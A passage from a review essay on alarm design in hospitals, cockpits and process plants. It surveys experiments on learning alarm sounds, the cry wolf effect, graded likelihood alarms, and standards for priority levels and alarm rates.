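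Many hospital alarms also fail Patterson's condition about urgency. *A Human Factors Evaluation of Auditory Displays in Medical Electrical Equipment* (Wee, 2014) cites two studies, one by Momtahan and colleagues in 1993 and one later, which found that how urgent many alarms sound does not match how urgently the patient needs attention. A nurse who cannot name an alarm may therefore be unable to tell from its sound whether it can wait.

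At the bedside, nurses have clues besides the alarm sound itself. In the survey *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, 73% of nurses disagreed that it was difficult to tell which device by a patient's bed was sounding. Only 20% thought they could identify the patient, the source and the urgency from sounds and lights alone, for instance from elsewhere on the ward. The survey didn't test whether the nurses were right, but their answers fit the idea that they identify many alarms by seeing which machine is flashing or hearing where the noise comes from. Experiments that play recordings through headphones remove those clues, so they measure how well people identify alarms from the sound alone.

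### Eight melodies that share a rhythm

The 2006 edition of IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, gave each of eight kinds of problem its own melody, in the hope that staff would learn the melodies and recognise the source of an alarm at once. The table shows the medium-priority versions as Wee lists them. C4 is middle C and C5 is an octave above it.

| Problem | Notes | Shape of the melody |
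|---|---|---|
| General | C4–C4–C4 | One repeated note |
| Oxygen | C5–B4–A4 | Falls in small steps |
| Power failure | C5–C4–C4 | Drops an octave and stays there |
| Temperature | C4–D4–E4 | Rises in small steps |
| Cardiovascular | C4–E4–G4 | Rises in larger steps |
| Ventilation | C4–A4–F4 | Leaps up, then comes partway back |
| Infusion (drips and drug pumps) | C5–D4–G4 | Leaps down, then comes partway back |
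| Perfusion (blood flow through tissue) | C4–F♯4–C4 | Leaps up, then returns |

The high-priority version adds two notes after a short gap, plays twice as fast and repeats the whole pattern, for a total of ten notes. Staff therefore had to learn sixteen sounds.

Wee found no tests of these melodies published before the standard, so she tested them herself. In her first experiment, 38 students alternated practice with tests for about 35 minutes, and 12 reached the target of two perfect tests in a row. A week later, 33 of the 38 came back for more practice, and only 9 reached the target.

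The students confused high-priority and medium-priority alarms less than 3% of the time. Nearly all their errors were in identifying the melodies. By the end of the first session, they named about 80% of the sounds correctly on average, or six or seven of the eight melodies. Students with formal musical training reached 91%, while those without it reached 59%, or fewer than five melodies.

Patterson's listeners knew about nine of their ten cockpit warnings after a similar amount of practice. The comparison is rough, because Wee's students had to learn two versions of each melody and took a different test. A hospital cannot assume that its staff are musical, so the lower figure is more relevant for the melodies. Accuracy also fell from about three-quarters to about a third when the students had to do simple arithmetic at the same time.

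Wee repeated the experiment with 22 critical care nurses, who had an average of 13 years' experience, because the sounds might make more sense to people who know what perfusion is. None reached the target in the first session. One reached it in the second, and another five managed a single perfect test. The nurses may have done worse than the students because fewer of them had musical training, but their medical knowledge clearly did not make the melodies easy.

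The standard also supplied memory aids, such as singing "VEN-TI-LATE" to the ventilation melody or thinking of power failure as an old gramophone running down. In both experiments Wee taught these aids to about half the participants, who were no more accurate than the rest. Most of the students taught the aids asked her to explain at least one. Nearly all the students, with or without the official aids, made up their own, such as a resemblance to a phone's ringtone.

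The sounds were hard to learn because they had so much in common. All eight used the same rhythm, speed, tone quality and one-octave range, and all began on a C. Listeners could tell them apart only by pitch. A listener who notices that the notes rise can narrow the choice to the temperature and cardiovascular alarms, but must then judge how large the steps are. The second note is 294 hertz in one melody and 330 hertz in the other. Many people without musical training cannot reliably judge the size of the step when they have nothing to compare it to.

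The students' mistakes fit this account. They persistently confused the temperature alarm with the cardiovascular alarm, and the infusion alarm with the ventilation alarm. Wee attributes both confusions to similar shapes, which is plainly right for the first pair. The second pair move in opposite directions, but each leaps widely and then comes about halfway back, so a listener may remember the leap but forget its direction.

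Patterson had shown that people confuse sounds with the same rhythm, and in 1986 he and his colleagues proposed hospital alarms with different rhythms. The committees did not adopt them, and Wee suspects this was because manufacturers were reluctant to replace hardware that could play only simple tones. The later melodies had to fit rhythms that an earlier standard had fixed, which left very little room for improvement. Wee redesigned the temperature melody to be as different as the rules allowed, but after she accounted for musical training, participants did no better than before. Foley and colleagues cite a study that also varied the alarms' tone quality, in which nurses recognised them better.

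### Sounds that suggest their meaning

In 2020 the standard replaced the melodies with auditory icons, which resemble or suggest what they stand for. The cardiovascular alarm is now a heartbeat, and the ventilation alarm is someone breathing in and out.

During work on the new standard, McDougall, Edworthy and colleagues compared the old melodies with four new sets of eight sounds (*The learnability and localizability of auditory alarms*). One set consisted of auditory icons, and others used the rhythms of words or simple acoustic metaphors. People recognised the sounds in all four new sets more easily than the melodies, and the icons most easily. They were also better at locating the sounds in three of the new sets, which could help a nurse find the right bed.

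Icons could be easier because they suggest their own meanings and because they differ from each other in many ways at once. A heartbeat and a breath, for example, have little in common as sounds. The result for the other sets suggests that variety matters a good deal by itself. Sounds built on word rhythms did better than the melodies, even though the rhythm of a word is a much weaker hint than the sound of breathing.

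*Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) cites earlier research in which people identified the icons with 80% accuracy after one exposure and 95 to 100% after a few. Patterson's listeners identified fewer than four warnings in ten on their first trial.

Their own experiment tested whether the advantage lasts when people are busy. The 83 volunteers, whose average age was 20, took part online. About half learned three icons: breathing for respiratory rate, bubbling for blood oxygen, and a power saw failing to start for a technical fault. The others learned three variants of the old general alarm. Each volunteer heard every alarm three times. They then watched letters appear one by one on screen and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown two letters earlier. During this task, alarms sounded at intervals, and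 the volunteers clicked on a box to identify them. There were three scenarios of about four minutes each.

Volunteers who saw icons identified about 10.7 alarms correctly on average, and those who heard tones identified about 9.6. The article does not state the maximum score, but if it is the twelve alarms in one scenario, accuracy was about 89% with icons and 80% with tones. Responses took about 2.9 seconds with icons and between 3.4 and 3.8 seconds with tones. Neither kind of alarm gave a clear overall advantage on the letter task. Half the volunteers had learned the alarms as "first", "second" and "third" instead of by the name of the problem, but this made no difference to how well they identified the alarms.

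This is good evidence that icons help, but it does not show how much they help in a hospital. The tones were easy to outperform because two of the three were identical until their last two notes. The volunteers used the alarms minutes after learning them, so the experiment did not test memory over weeks. Edworthy also led the project that produced the icons, as disclosed in the article, so a replication by researchers with no stake in them would be useful.

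The 2020 standard adds a short burst of pulses to each icon to show how serious the problem is, with five fast pulses for high priority and three slower ones for medium. *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy* (Shin, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested more informative bursts, combining a heartbeat with four different ones that indicated whether blood pressure was rising or falling and whether the change was moderate or severe. Twenty-six clinicians and 19 students identified the alarms while fitting pegs into a board. They were right 80% of the time with an earlier version of the bursts and 90% with a new version that used rougher, gliding tones. The clinicians were slower than the students (5.4 seconds against 4.7), but the experiment found no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

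Building alarms from parts in this way gives listeners less to learn. If the same four bursts worked with every icon, the seven icons in the new standard would make 28 alarms from eleven parts. But someone who recognises 95% of icons and 90% of bursts would identify both correctly about 86% of the time, if the two kinds of mistake are independent. Shin and colleagues used only one icon, so whether people could identify all 28 alarms is unknown.

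### Speech and colour

Spoken words, like written ones, need hardly any learning. Patterson considered voice warnings easy to learn and difficult to forget or confuse. More recently, researchers have also tried "spearcons", recordings of speech sped up into a brief sound. Edworthy and colleagues acknowledge that both spoken alarms and spearcons can outperform auditory icons, even though Edworthy helped develop the icons.

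The committees responsible for the medical standard still did not consider speech a viable option. They would have had to choose a language for a global standard, probably English, and many devices of the time reproduced speech badly. Patients and visitors would also have understood every alarm. These objections are much weaker in a control room where everyone speaks the same language and no patients are listening.

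In any workplace, speech takes time and is hard to talk over. In a prototype warning that Patterson built, one spoken message lasted almost as long as six plays of the warning sound. He therefore wanted a voice to support the emergency sounds, not replace them. Shin and colleagues, citing other research, add that voice alerts are less reliable in noisy places and that spearcons take considerable mental effort when the listener is doing something else. So speech largely removes the limit on how many meanings people can learn, but it allows fewer alarms in a given time.

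A coloured light can stay on until the operator looks at it, and people can identify more hues than pitches, as Miller's figures showed. But according to Wee, roughly 8% of men and 0.5% of women are colour blind, so designers should not rely on hue alone. For this reason, traffic lights also use position, with red always at the top.

### Alarms that sound together

Almost all of these experiments played one alarm at a time. In practice, a second alarm may start before the first has stopped, and one sound can mask another, making it inaudible. According to *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms*, this can happen when the two have similar frequencies. Foley and colleagues report that other alarms, and even a ringing telephone, can mask urgent alarms in operating rooms and intensive care.

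A sound is harder to mask when its energy is spread over several frequencies. Patterson recommended at least four strong components, so that a noise covering one or two of them leaves the rest audible. The Boeing 747's overspeed warning had only one, at about 3,100 hertz, where a worn turbine or pump could drown it out. Partial masking can also change how an alarm sounds. Patterson calculated that the noise of level flight would mask most components of the Boeing 727's fire bell, so the crew would hear a thinner sound than the one they had tested on the ground and might not recognise it.

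Two alarms can be hard to identify even when both are audible. Foley and colleagues describe a study in which 14 nurses listened to a standardised set of alarms. Only two nurses identified every alarm, and the group did significantly worse when there was any overlap between alarms. Overlapping alarms blend, and if they share a rhythm and tone quality, listeners have little basis for telling which notes belong to which alarm.

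Measurements of the medical sounds show how much this depends on their design. Ishida and Fujii (2025), in *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*, compared the alarms' frequency patterns on a scale where 1 means that two patterns match exactly. Every pair of old melodies scored at least 0.99, while pairs of new sounds scored between 0.886 and 0.985. They then mixed the alarms with noise and trained software to identify them. When two alarms sounded together, the best program named both correctly 19% of the time for the old melodies and 51% for the new sounds, and at least one correctly 68% and 94% of the time, respectively. These results indicate that the new sounds stay more distinct when they overlap, but they are not estimates of a nurse's accuracy, because software does not hear as people do.

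Even with the better sounds, the software missed one of the two alarms about half the time. Another solution is to stop alarms from overlapping. In the plan for aircraft that Patterson worked from, the higher-priority warning took precedence when two conflicted. This requires a single system that controls all the sounds, but hospitals buy their equipment piece by piece, and a ventilator from one manufacturer generally cannot detect that a pump from another is already sounding.

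### How far the number depends on the signals

The size of a set of alarm sounds is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Beginners mastered ten varied cockpit sounds, while most people failed to master eight melodies that shared a rhythm. Auditory icons seem easier to learn than either. The experiments used at most eight icons in a set, which was too few to reach the limit of what people can learn. Edworthy and colleagues expect the advantage of icons over tones to grow in larger sets. Designers may run out of suitable sounds before they reach the limit of what people can learn. Breathing is an obvious choice for a ventilator, but no everyday sound means "unauthorised login" or "reactor feed composition".

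It is also unclear how long people remember the alarms they have learned. In the experiments with detailed results, the longest gap between learning and testing was about a week, after which Patterson's listeners had forgotten almost three in ten warnings. Some alarms sound only once in several years. People may be able to identify icons for longer, because they can still guess the meaning of one they have forgotten, but confirming this would require a test after six months or a year.

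Students are a reasonable substitute for clinicians in experiments on learning alarm sounds. Wee's nurses were no better than her students at learning melodies, and Shin's clinicians were about as accurate as the students. But students' results are a poor guide to how nurses respond near the end of a night shift, when they have other patients to think about and may not be listening for an alarm.

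Six alarm sounds is a sensible number to plan for when the sounds are arbitrary and operators rarely practise them. Eight to ten looks achievable if the sounds have distinct rhythms or suggest their meaning, and spoken words could allow many more. If the sounds differ only in pitch, many people will struggle to learn even five.

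## Experiments on responding to unreliable alarms

Volunteers who learn alarm sounds in a laboratory only have to name them, while operators also have to decide whether to act. Operators who know an alarm well may still not respond to it because the last ten were false, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. The effect is strong in experiments where people have only the alarm to go on, and much weaker where they can check whether it is true. Researchers have also tested whether alarms work better when they show how likely they are to be true, and how many levels of likelihood are useful.

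### The cry wolf effect

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms by threatening people with electric shocks. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes his experiments on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and the chance to protect oneself. In one experiment, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and people could protect themselves at any point before it. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, so in the next experiment Breznitz used instructions to control when people decided. He also studied people's fear, and tried to restore their belief in the warnings by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

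Control room operators are in a different position because their alarms come by the hundred, interrupt other work, and usually signal danger to someone else. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) came closer to these conditions in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red light with a cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency.

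About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same shares of true alarms, found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

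Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one, although it feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose that 30% of alarms are true and that a missed danger is as bad as a needless response. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. Someone who matches, responding to a random 30% of alarms, is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If a missed danger is far worse than a needless response, the best strategy is to respond to every alarm.

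### When 10% to 90% of alarms are true

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range in four experiments with 256 participants. Each played the operator of a chemical plant. About six times a minute, a container of product reached a control station, and an automatic system showed a green light if the quality seemed acceptable and a red one if it did not. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they calculated how much of each chemical to order.

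The alarm system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones in all five groups. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of how often the system had been right and wrong. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, and the points were worth money.

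In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, the average response rate was about 16% in the group with 10% true alarms and close to 100% in the groups with 70% and 90%. The averages at the lower end resemble probability matching, but individuals varied widely. Of the 35 participants for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all. Of the 21 for whom 70% or 90% were true, 16 responded to nearly all alarms.

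Most of these participants therefore used an all-or-none strategy, whereas only a tenth of Bliss's students did. The practice with feedback, the exact figures and the payments may explain some of the difference, because they made it clearer which strategy would earn more. Participants who mixed their responses tended to act more often than matching would predict. They responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were true, and to 66% when 50% were.

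Response rose most sharply between 50 and 70% true alarms, but this range is not a universal minimum for alarm reliability. When both kinds of error carry equal penalties, responding is the better choice once more than half of alarms are true, so the rise came roughly where the payments would lead us to expect it. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by David Getty and others in which people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true and slowed down at 25%.

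In a 2013 meta-analysis that Ruskin and colleagues cite, automated aids improved performance when they were more than 67% reliable. Designers should be careful with this figure because an aid can be 99% reliable overall while most of its alarms are false, as with the detector that had a 1% false-alarm rate. The meta-analysis also included a warning that no single minimum suits every kind of work.

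### When operators can check an alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check a container before deciding. A check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which the students could not work on the orders. The researchers expected people to check most when about half the alarms were true, and to ignore alarms when 90% were false.

Participants in the groups where most alarms were false checked nearly all of them. Nobody in the groups with 10% or 30% true alarms ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and only two people ignored more than half. As a result, the group with 10% true alarms made the most accurate decisions. They were right about 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group with 70% true alarms, because participants with more reliable alarms often responded without checking.

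Checking reduced the number of orders participants completed. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", since a missed fault and a needless rework had the same effect on payment. Participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one. Their role as plant operators may have encouraged this caution, which would usually be appropriate in a real plant.

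Participants checked alarms only slightly less often when checking was harder. In the third experiment, with 60 students, each check involved both temperature and pressure and took about 14 seconds. Only 3 of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Students checked alarms less often when they had a heavier workload. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in a set order. When 10% of alarms were true, students ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, students mostly responded without checking. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% were true.

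So a quick check can prevent most of the cry wolf effect if operators have time for it. Real checks are seldom this good, because they can be slow or inconclusive, and the operator may have several more alarms waiting. Where no check is possible and a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond every time. Airlines usually take this approach with the cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible collision.

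### Missing what seldom appears

A person can also check an alarm and fail to see the problem. Experiments on visual search show that this happens more often when the problem is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group indicated that when targets were rare, people could still distinguish them from other objects about as well, but were less willing to report one. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback corrected this.

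An alarm should reduce the problem, because danger is more common among the cases it selects. In the worked example of a danger present in one case per thousand, 8.7% of alarms were true. But the danger is still absent in more than nine out of ten of the alarms someone checks. If the check calls for judgement, such as reading an X-ray or a page of computer logs, the search experiments suggest that the checker will dismiss a larger share of the true alarms than if true alarms were common.

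The experiments by Manzey and colleagues don't settle whether this happens. In the group where only 10% of alarms were true, participants judged about 98% of alarms correctly. The system's hit and false-alarm rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers in that group, of which about 4 were true. An error rate of 2% is less than one error per 42 alarms, but if all the errors were missed faults, participants would have missed about a fifth of the faults the system flagged. The check also gave a clear answer, so it was an easier search than most.

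*Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) modelled people as gathering evidence until they have enough to decide, and found that participants needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it. When an operator checks a rare alarm, experience may therefore bias them towards deciding that nothing is there, while the alarm may bias them towards deciding that something is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the alarm has been wrong.

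### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and misses do different kinds of damage. Joachim Meyer, who in 2001 introduced the distinction between compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong), argued that the two are largely independent. On his account, false alarms make people slower or less willing to act on an alarm, while misses make them stop relying on silence and watch the process themselves. False alarms also waste responses, and watching the process takes up attention even when no alarm is sounding.

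The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues fits this account. In the three groups with the most false alarms, between 50 and 90% of alarms were false, but the green light was right 98, 93 or 86% of the time, and everyone relied on it. In the group where the green light was right only 41% of the time, two of the ten participants treated more than 90% of green lights as alarms, even though their red lights were almost always correct.

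Reliance seems fragile when people have time to check. In the second experiment, participants almost never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of those that were right 93% of the time. When they also had the coolant task, the same drop in accuracy raised checking to only about 9%. This part of the research was exploratory, and it can't cleanly separate the effect of false alarms from that of misses because the base rate changed both figures together.

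According to Ruskin and colleagues, other experiments, by Stephen Rice and by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, found that each kind of error affects both compliance and reliance. Manzey and colleagues agree about the later experiments but count a 2006 study by Dixon and Wickens as evidence for separate effects, so researchers disagree on how to interpret the main results. Treating the effects as separate is a reasonable first approximation, but a designer shouldn't assume that false alarms have no effect on reliance.

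An unreliable alarm can also reduce trust in other alarms, which matters more for the number of categories. Ruskin and colleagues describe experiments in which people used up to eight automated aids at once. When one aid made errors, people quickly lost trust in the others, even though those made none. These results suggest that one bad category can make operators trust several good ones less, so removing it may improve the whole system by more than its share of false alarms would indicate.

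Designers still have to choose which errors to accept. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, concluded that higher false-alarm rates can be justified because systems prone to misses appear to harm performance. In their experiments, a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. Their conclusion conflicts with some of the experiments on certainty levels below, which suggest raising alarm thresholds.

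### Conflict alerts in real air traffic

Ruskin and colleagues cite an estimate that 62% of the conflict alerts American air traffic controllers receive in en route centres, and 44% in the facilities around airports, need no action. If the cry wolf effect worked in control rooms as it does in the simplest experiments, we would expect controllers to be missing real conflicts.

In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined records of 495 conflict alerts at en route air traffic control centres to see whether frequent false alerts made controllers less responsive to true ones. They classed 45% of the alerts as false, with a range from 28% to 58% between centres. They found that controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but found no evidence that these were true alerts or that those controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course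 before the alert appeared.

The experiments on checking help explain this result. Controllers are already watching both aircraft on the radar display, so they can ignore false alerts selectively, which Manzey's participants could not do without a check. The number of unanswered alarms is therefore a poor measure of the cry wolf effect, because some of those alarms need no response and others concern problems the operator has already solved.

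The seriousness of the danger also seems to matter. Ruskin and colleagues cite research in which controllers treated low-altitude warnings as more urgent than conflict alerts and responded to them faster, although a larger share of low-altitude warnings need no intervention. The cry wolf effect can still occur in air traffic control, as it did when the controller dismissed a correct low-altitude warning as "yet another erroneous alert", and a few hundred records could easily contain no such case. But the records do show that a high share of false alarms need not lead to widespread neglect among skilled people who can see the raw data.

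### Alarms that show how certain they are

Many operators have no radar display to consult. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed giving them more information in the alarm itself, by using several thresholds instead of one. A score just above the lowest threshold might turn on a yellow light, and a score above the highest a red one. Researchers call this a likelihood alarm system. They count its "stages", including the green light or silence that means no alarm, so a three-stage system has two certainty levels and a four-stage system usually has three. (Sorkin's own four-stage system was an exception: it split the no-alarm state in two.)

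Graded alarms let operators believe strong alarms without having to believe weak ones. They may also protect operators' trust, because a yellow light only indicates a possible problem, so it isn't wrong if there turns out to be none.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes an earlier experiment in which people responded to about 70% of alarms from an ordinary system whose alarms were true 43% of the time. When the researchers divided the same alarms into red ones, 88% of which were true, and yellow ones, 29% of which were true, people responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow. They ignored more alarms overall, but most of the ones they ignored were false.

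Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage of a three-level system over a two-level one. Results for systems with more than three levels are mixed. A 1991 experiment by Shurtleff compared systems with four, six and eight levels. The four-level and eight-level systems outperformed an ordinary alarm, but none of the three was better than another.

### Two, three or four stages

Wiczorek and colleagues then compared alarm systems with two, three and four stages. They used the chemical plant simulation with 44 students. In every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and participants could not check them. The systems all raised 68 alarms per 100 containers and differed only in how they coloured them. The table shows the average number of containers participants sent for repair.

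| System | Light | Times shown | Share that are true | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

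Another possible explanation is that the extra colours in the four-stage system helped only by showing participants a better threshold for responding. Participants responded to most red and amber lights and almost no yellow ones, as if the system had only two stages, divided between yellow and amber.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* (2019) by adding a fourth system, an ordinary two-stage alarm with its threshold at that higher point. It produced far fewer alarms, and 69% of them were true. The other three systems were unchanged. Sixty students took part, about 15 per system, and 59 were included in the analysis. They practised on 100 containers with feedback, saw how often each light had been right, and then judged another 100 while calculating chemical orders. A new container arrived every six seconds, and participants lost two points for each wrong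 decision.

The main measure was joint human-machine sensitivity, which treats the person and the alarm system as a single detector. It is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Here the hit rate is the share of faulty containers that the person repaired, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones. Repairing 84% of faulty containers and 16% of good ones gives a d′ of about 2. Repairing the same share of both gives zero. The alarm system's own d′ was 1.7 in every condition.

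The analysis ranked all participants together and averaged the ranks for each system. A high rank is good for sensitivity and bad for misses.

| System | Average rank for sensitivity | Average rank for missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, low threshold | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Three stages | 23 | 39.9 |
| Four stages | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Two stages, high threshold | 51.6 | 14 |

The high-threshold alarm was significantly better than each of the others on both measures. Sensitivity was significantly better with the four-stage alarm than with the low-threshold alarm, and the three-stage alarm did not differ significantly from either of these. Needless repairs differed less, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Performance on the chemical orders was similar with every system.

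People missed the fewest faults with the high-threshold alarm, even though that alarm itself misses the most. The counts from the earlier experiment help explain why. Of the 30 faulty containers, the low threshold catches about 29 and the high threshold about 23. But people ignore so many low-threshold alarms that, if they choose which ones to answer at random, they would repair only about 16 faulty containers. With the four-stage alarm, they would repair about 20. Everyone with the high-threshold alarm followed it exactly, so they repaired every faulty container it caught.

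By following the detector exactly, participants also added nothing to it. They had no information beyond the lights, so the best they could do was avoid wasting the detector's information. For such cases, Manzey and colleagues conclude that if most alarms are true and people will respond to all of them anyway, the designer might as well automate the response.

Many people treated the four stages as two, at least in part. Of the 14 people with the four-stage system, ten ignored most yellow warnings, as if they were green, and about half responded to nearly every amber warning, as if it were red. At most half of the group can therefore have reduced the four stages to exactly two. Some of the others must have treated amber as a middle level and responded to only some of those warnings.

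The task gave participants little reason to do anything else, because they could only repair a container or leave it, and two possible actions need only two categories. Under the definition of an alarm category used here, amber counts as a separate category only if the operator should respond to it differently, such as by checking first. Zirk and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by St. John and Manes that did let participants check. They searched a display with the help of a six-stage system and could hold the mouse over a location for a second to see it more clearly. They did better than people with an ordinary alarm, but the researchers did not compare six stages with three, so it remains unknown how many stages are useful.

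Other results from the same laboratory are more favorable to four stages. In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) compared three, four and five stages with 48 participants. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, and the difference between four and five was not significant. Balaud and Manzey judged four stages best, meaning three certainty levels plus silence. This is the best available answer for people who have no other information, but it rests on small groups in closely related simulations, which could easily fail to detect a modest advantage of a fifth stage.

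The case for a high threshold also depends on how serious each kind of error is. Zirk and colleagues penalised a missed fault and a needless repair equally. Suppose instead that a missed fault carried ten times the penalty. Someone who answered all 68 low-threshold alarms would make about 39 needless repairs and miss one fault, for a total penalty equal to 49 needless repairs. With the high-threshold alarm, they would make about 11 needless repairs and miss 7 faults, for a total equal to 81. The low threshold has this advantage only if people answer every alarm, and in the experiments they didn't do so unprompted when the penalties were equal. Higher stakes, a rule or a quick check might persuade them to.

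Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers would choose the high threshold, since designers could be held responsible for dangers they had deliberately left out. They recommend a four-stage system as a compromise because, in their view, people comply well with it, and designers can keep the low threshold that fail-safe engineering calls for. They also see a use for higher thresholds in hospitals, where many conditions develop gradually, so a higher threshold may delay the alarm rather than prevent it.

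How often each alarm level is right also depends on the base rate of faults, which was 30% in these experiments and is usually far lower at work. The red light came with the message that the molecular weight was "too high", and it was right 88% of the time. If only 1% of containers were faulty and the thresholds stayed the same, the red light would be right about 14% of the time, amber about 2% and yellow about 0.5%. The colours would still rank the alarms correctly by how likely a fault was, but the red light's message, which presents the fault as certain, would be wrong about six times in seven.

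## Priority levels and alarm rates in control rooms

The coloured lights in those experiments showed how likely a fault was. Control rooms, cockpits and hospital equipment more often grade alarms by priority, and the main standards all use about three levels. Standards for process plants also limit how many alarms an operator should receive. Researchers at Louisiana State University tested those limits by having students and working operators run a simulated pipeline.

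### Three levels in plants, airliners and hospitals

Process plants follow three closely related documents: the EEMUA 191 guide, the American standard ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre draws on all three to give a target of three priority levels, with about 80% of the alarms that sound being low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. ISA-18.2 also allows a fourth level above "high", for fewer than 1% of alarms. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 25.1322, governs alarms on American airliners, and IEC 60601-1-8 governs those on medical devices and defines the hospital alarm sounds.

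| Field | Levels | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants | High, medium, low (sometimes a fourth) | How bad the consequences would be, and how soon the operator must act |
| Airliners | Warning, caution, advisory | Warning: the crew must know at once and act at once. Caution: know at once, act later. Advisory: know, and perhaps act later |
| Medical devices | High, medium, low | How badly the patient could be harmed, and how soon |

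The airliner levels come closest to giving each level its own response. Warnings are red and cautions amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Three levels aren't enough to order every alert, so designers must also rank alerts within the warning and caution levels where necessary. For example, the six emergency sounds that Patterson recommended would all be warnings. The crew would know from the level only that they must act at once, and would need the sound to identify the emergency.

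The medical standard assigns priority by the severity of the possible harm (death or irreversible injury, reversible injury, or minor injury and discomfort) and by how soon it would begin (immediate, prompt or delayed). These nine combinations reduce to three levels, so very different situations can share a level. A threat to life that will take a long time to develop is medium priority, and so is discomfort that begins at once. A nurse who sees "medium" therefore knows how quickly to respond but not how severe the harm could be.

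The evidence for having three levels is thin. The aviation regulation defines its levels without giving evidence for them. The medical grid is based on reasoning about harm, and doesn't show that staff respond better to three levels than to two or four. For process plants, David Strobhar, a human factors engineer who helped commission the Louisiana research, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA based its alarm-rate targets on consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. The number of levels and the 80/15/5 split probably have a similar origin.

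Three priority levels are easy to learn, since three is well below the limits found in experiments on identifying signals. It is less clear whether operators need the third level. A plant operator has to act on every alarm whatever its priority, so the levels matter only when several alarms need attention at once, and how often that happens depends on the alarm rate.

The process-plant targets above come from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, and designers should check older figures against it. It has separate sections on alerts, events and prompts, which it does not class as alarms, and on "highly managed" alarms, which plants control more strictly than the rest. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives an example of a highly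 managed alarm, one that a plant relies on to reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten, provided that the operator responds correctly. The label refers to how the plant looks after the alarm, so it need not add a priority level for operators to learn.

### Limits for calm periods and for upsets

The limits differ between a plant that is running steadily and one that has just had a major upset. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) sets out the bands from EEMUA's original 1999 guide and adds the two marked "possibly" to fill gaps in the guide.

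| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, on average | Fewer than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| Just after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
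| | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with |
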